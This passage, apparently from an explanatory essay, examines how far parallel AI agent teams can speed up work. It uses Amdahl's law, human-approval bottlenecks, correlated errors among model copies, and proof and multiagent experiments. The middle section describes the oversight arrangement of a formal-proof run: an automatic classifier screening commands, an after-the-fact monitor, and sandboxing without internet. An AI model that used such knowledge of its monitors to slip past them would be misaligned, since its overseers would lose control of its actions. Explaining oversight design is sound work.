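| Finite simple groups | Dozens | 24 days | 43.1 million | Supplied a blueprint and directed the agents |

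Axiom's project went a little beyond translation, turning up 34 noteworthy deviations from the published record that needed resolving. In the most serious case, the agents' checking exposed a false key claim in a 1986 argument. Huxiu reports that the AI repaired the argument by proving a new theorem with the group theorists Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, building on a theory that Solomon had published in 1976.

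### Work that has to be done in sequence

Nine women can't produce a baby in one month, as the old joke about project management has it. Computer scientists use a formula called Amdahl's law for the same problem. If a fraction *s* of a job has to be done in sequence and *N* equally fast workers divide the rest perfectly, the job goes faster by a factor of

1/(*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*).

Suppose a tenth of a job must be done in sequence. Ten copies finish it 5.3 times as fast as one, 100 copies 9.2 times and 1,000 copies 9.9 times. No number of copies can finish it more than ten times as fast, because the sequential tenth still takes as long as before.

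Faster copies can raise that limit if the AI does the sequential part too. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes an optional fast mode that generates text up to 2.5 times as fast. If text generation were the only thing taking time, this would raise the limit from 10 to as much as 25. If the sequential tenth is waiting for cells to grow or for a court to rule, the limit stays at 10.

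Formal proof has an unusually small sequential part because agents can build on statements that nobody has proved yet. If one of those statements turns out to be false, the work built on it is wasted, so other agents in the first Fermat project usually checked that a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it. A drug developer can't safely assume the result of a trial in the same way, and has to wait for it.

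Amdahl's law also leaves out coordination overhead. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), teams of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. As teams grew, a smaller share of the agents' proposed changes made it into the shared program, and this share fell steeply for two older models. Some newer models avoided conflicts mainly by rarely editing one another's files. Only Claude Sonnet 5 shared a fair amount of code and still got most of its changes accepted.

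All the games were bad, with baffling interfaces and speeds unsuited to human players. It made little difference whether the researchers appointed a chief executive, assigned roles or let the agents organise themselves. Judging whether a game is fun requires taste, and using 80 agents apparently doesn't make up for their poor taste.

### When every agent needs human approval

Deference also adds sequential work. Suppose 1,000 agents each need one five-minute approval from a person every hour. The approvals take 5,000 minutes an hour, which would occupy about 83 people working without breaks. Covering all 24 hours in eight-hour shifts would take 250 people a day. If the agents become ten times as fast and still need one approval for the same amount of work, about 833 people would have to be reviewing at any moment.

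Even with enough reviewers, an agent still has to wait for each approval. Suppose an agent works for an hour, then waits five minutes for approval, so each cycle takes 65 minutes. If the agent works ten times as fast, the cycle takes 6 + 5 = 11 minutes, so it gets through only 5.9 times as much work. Even an agent that worked instantly would get through only 13 times as much, because each cycle would still include the five-minute wait.

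At the same rate of approvals, the 28.7-hour Fermat run would have needed about 2,400 hours of review, more than a year of one person's full-time work. Instead, people set boundaries in advance and left individual approvals to software. Martin describes an automatic classifier that checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor that reviewed the agents' actions afterwards. Each agent also worked in a closed environment without internet access.

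A company could keep people involved by sending them only the difficult requests. If 5% of requests need a person, just over four reviewers can handle 1,000 agents. This works only if the system can identify that 5%, just as the AI in the supplier example had to recognise which orders were hard for it. Amplification would train a model to predict what the overseer and her helpers would decide. Requests would no longer have to wait for a person, but the worry about imperfect imitation would return.

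### Copies that make the same mistakes

Adding people to a group helps less when they tend to make similar mistakes, and copies of one model are about as alike as workers can be. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same moment gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another, researchers asked each agent in a group to make something impressive. More than half chose one of two kinds of program, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures, although they could have warned one another.

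Behavior that is harmless in one agent can keep a large group from getting much done. When agents shared a computer system with limited capacity, they all kept repeating their requests to run jobs, up to 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

This similarity also limits what repeated attempts can achieve. A thousand copies will almost certainly solve a problem that one copy solves 2% of the time, but they won't solve one that requires an approach the model never thinks of. A thousand people with different educations would be more likely to include someone who thinks of that approach.

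Copies can still behave differently if they have different information or instructions. Anthropic's researchers used the same model in two ways to search 15 software projects for security flaws. Agents working independently on assigned sections found 21 flaws, while a team of 45 agents that divided up the work itself found 266, using about four times as much text. Roughly half of the flaws the team found were outside the areas assigned to the independent agents, and within those areas the two methods were about equally efficient. But only 12 flaws appeared on both lists, so organising the same model's agents differently led them to mostly different flaws.

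Copies can also correct one another. On the last day of the first Fermat project, one agent approved a false lemma, and another found a counterexample by calculating a case that the first had only argued about. A copy that checks by a different method may therefore catch an error even though its weights are identical, so giving a reviewer a different test to run is more useful than duplicating it.

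Sharing information is harder. Anthropic's researchers gave groups of four agents a choice, such as which candidate to hire. Facts known to all four agents supported the wrong option, while facts that were each known to only one agent supported the right one. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models 17% to 36%. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Human groups have the same weakness, but these results suggest a problem for any scheme in which an overseer combines pieces of information from many helpers.

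### Can more time replace insight?

Whether enough ordinary work can replace exceptional insight depends partly on how early a worker can tell that an idea will fail. Suppose a solution requires 15 choices in a row, with 30 options each time, and only a complete attempt can be tested. There are about 1.4 × 10²² possible attempts (30¹⁵). A million AI copies, each trying one per second, would need about 450 million years to try them all.

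If they could test each choice as they made it, they would need at most 15 × 30 = 450 tests. Good milestones similarly split the enormous search for a long proof into many small ones. But someone has to find the milestones, and for Fermat's Last Theorem they came from decades of work by human mathematicians.

Better judgment can help just as much. A worker who can't test the individual choices but can narrow each one to the three most promising options has only 3¹⁵, or about 14 million, combinations left to try. The same million copies would finish these in 15 seconds, while ten times as many copies with the original judgment would still need 45 million years. For problems like this, a modest gain in quality helps far more than any feasible gain in speed or numbers.

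Time is more valuable if workers can build on their earlier work. On the tenth day of the first Fermat project, an agent took just over two hours to finish a step that another agent had expected to take weeks. It explained that a proof it had written a few days earlier contained most of the hard part "in disguise". The agents could reuse earlier work without any change to their weights because the team shared a library, which had grown to nearly 30,000 theorems by the end.

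This is some evidence against the strongest reading of Byrnes's objection, since a group of frozen models produced a long series of results that built on one another. But the concepts were already in textbooks and papers, which the models had presumably learned from. Byrnes's harder case is a field whose basic concepts nobody has written down.

OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, comes closer to that case because it produced a new proof. For roughly 90 years, it had been an open question whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can, with a version in Lean. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026), 10,000 agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, which is about a century of continuous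 work by one agent.

A large team of agents evidently can solve a problem that people had failed to solve for generations. It is harder to tell how much the team's size helped, because the natural comparison is a single agent working for a century, which would take too long to test. Most of OpenAI's October proofs came from one agent each, so large teams aren't always necessary. Those agents may also have been better than people at many of the individual steps, in which case their success is weaker evidence of what copies of a human-level AI could do.
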